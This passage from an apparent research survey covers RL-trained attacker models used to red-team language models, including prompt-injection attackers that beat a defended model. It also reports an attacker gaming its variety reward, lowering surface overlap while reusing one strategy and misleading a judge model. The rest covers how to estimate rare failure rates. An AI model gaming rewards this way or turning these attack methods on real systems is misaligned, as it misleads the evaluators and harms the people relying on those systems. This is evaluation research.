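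Wen and colleagues report that an attacker can greatly improve its variety score without changing its strategy. An attacker trained to avoid repeated wording cut its overlap score from 0.56 to 0.02 and still succeeded every time. But the similarity in meaning between its texts, which was not part of the reward, rose from 0.65 to 0.72. A measure left out of training can therefore catch some of this gaming, but not all. When the reward penalised similarity in meaning, a language-model judge also rated the texts as almost completely different, and the researchers found the shared strategy only by reading the texts themselves.

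Wen and colleagues also noticed that runs with different random seeds converged on different strategies. A developer can therefore get some variety by training several attackers, but each one needs a full training run. If there were ten equally likely strategies, five runs would find about four of them and, with RL-Hammer's settings, would take almost half a million attempts in total.

Another approach is to draw variety from a source that training can't change. Padmakumar and colleagues gave their attacker 36,220 different prompts, built from specific examples of each goal and suggested ways to approach it. Success on the training goals rose from 34% to 85%, and successful attacks were only slightly less varied than the untrained model's. On goals the attacker had not trained on, success rose from 21% to 29%. Their more successful trained attackers also tended to be more varied, so success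 and variety need not conflict. An explicit variety reward improved some runs but made others collapse. Rahn and colleagues use a fixed question-writing model, which similarly stops the search from shrinking to a single question.

### What a failed training run shows

An attacker's reward can stay near zero either because the target has no weakness the attacker could exploit or because the attacker has had too few successes to learn from, and the training curve is flat in both cases.

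Judged by plain GRPO's results, Meta-SecAlign-8B would have looked safe, but PISmith and RL-Hammer both beat it.

The twelve hard settings of Burzyński and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how little a flat curve reveals. The curriculum had some success in all twelve, so none of the targets was fully robust, but direct training scored zero in eleven. Suppose a developer thinks a target is equally likely to be robust or vulnerable, and direct training misses a vulnerability eleven times in twelve. After a flat curve, the probability that the target is robust is

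0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 · 11/12) = 52%

The failed run moved the estimate by two percentage points. A training method that missed only one vulnerability in ten would have moved it to 91%. Burzyński and colleagues deliberately chose hard goals, so direct training would miss fewer vulnerabilities on ordinary goals. But a developer with a well-defended target faces much the same difficulty as they did.

A developer can learn more from a failed run by repeating the training on a target with a known weakness about as rare as the ones being sought. If the attacker finds that weakness, its failure on the real target is stronger evidence that that target has no similar weakness. The more attempts a run makes without a success, the lower the untrained attacker's success rate is likely to be, but this doesn't limit the success rate of a different attacker, or of texts that this attacker almost never writes.

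### Estimating how often a target fails

The attacker's success rate after a successful run doesn't measure how often users would see failures either, because training has changed what the attacker writes. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that finding an input that causes a failure does not establish how often the failure occurs. Estimating a frequency within about 10% by plain sampling requires around 100 failures, which takes 100 million queries if the rate is one in a million.

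#### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a much smaller sample. A model's answers vary, so even a query that looks safe has some probability u of producing the unwanted behaviour. They estimate u for each of several hundred queries and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log u)

According to extreme-value theory, the logarithm of the fraction of queries scoring above ψ should be close to a straight line in ψ when ψ is high enough. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

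If one query in 100 has a u of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a u of at least one in 10,000, the line implies that −log u for the riskiest query shrinks by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would then produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time.

Of the forecasts for the riskiest query, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast misuse at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were that close. The method depends heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest. It also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which isn't true of a trained attacker's queries. Most of the experiments measured u from the target's own token probabilities, because estimating it from repeated answers takes many more queries.

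#### Making failures more common, then correcting for it

Yang and colleagues estimate how often a model fails on one fixed input. They train a copy of the model to fail more often and sample outputs from the copy. They then average the outcomes, weighting each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The propensity bound makes a similar correction, but it averages logarithms and uses the result as a training reward.

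For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 samples to bring 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten. Plain sampling would have needed 92 million. Training the copy took another 38,400 samples. Even counting those, plain sampling would have needed more than 2,000 times as many samples, though training samples take more computation. The tests used models of 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and most of the events were the appearance of a particular token. Failures that depend on the meaning of a long answer may be harder to cover. If the copy seldom fails in one of the ways the original does, the estimate will usually be too low.

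#### Working up through levels of severity

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event for a target that returns only text by splitting the event into a series of more common ones. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most severe responses, searches for similar prompts that produce worse responses, and repeats. If a tenth of the prompts pass at each of four levels, the rare event has a probability of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The paper reports estimates for twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using as few as 200 queries.

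The method needs a graded measure of severity. Eshra and colleagues used the length and repetitiveness of responses, which are easier to grade than most failures a red-teamer looks for. They also drew their prompts from an artificial distribution over tokens, so they describe the results as reference measures for comparing models, not as rates to expect from real users.

#### When the estimate is zero

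Like a failed training run, a search for triggering inputs can find nothing. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that search methods therefore often return an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest events. They propose a scoring method that gives a finite score to an estimate of zero and lets the developer decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

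That choice changed which method did best in their tests on small models, where the true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their own method, which uses the model's internal activations instead of searching through texts, often did best when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. An older method that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, as a developer who prefers false alarms to missed failures would want.
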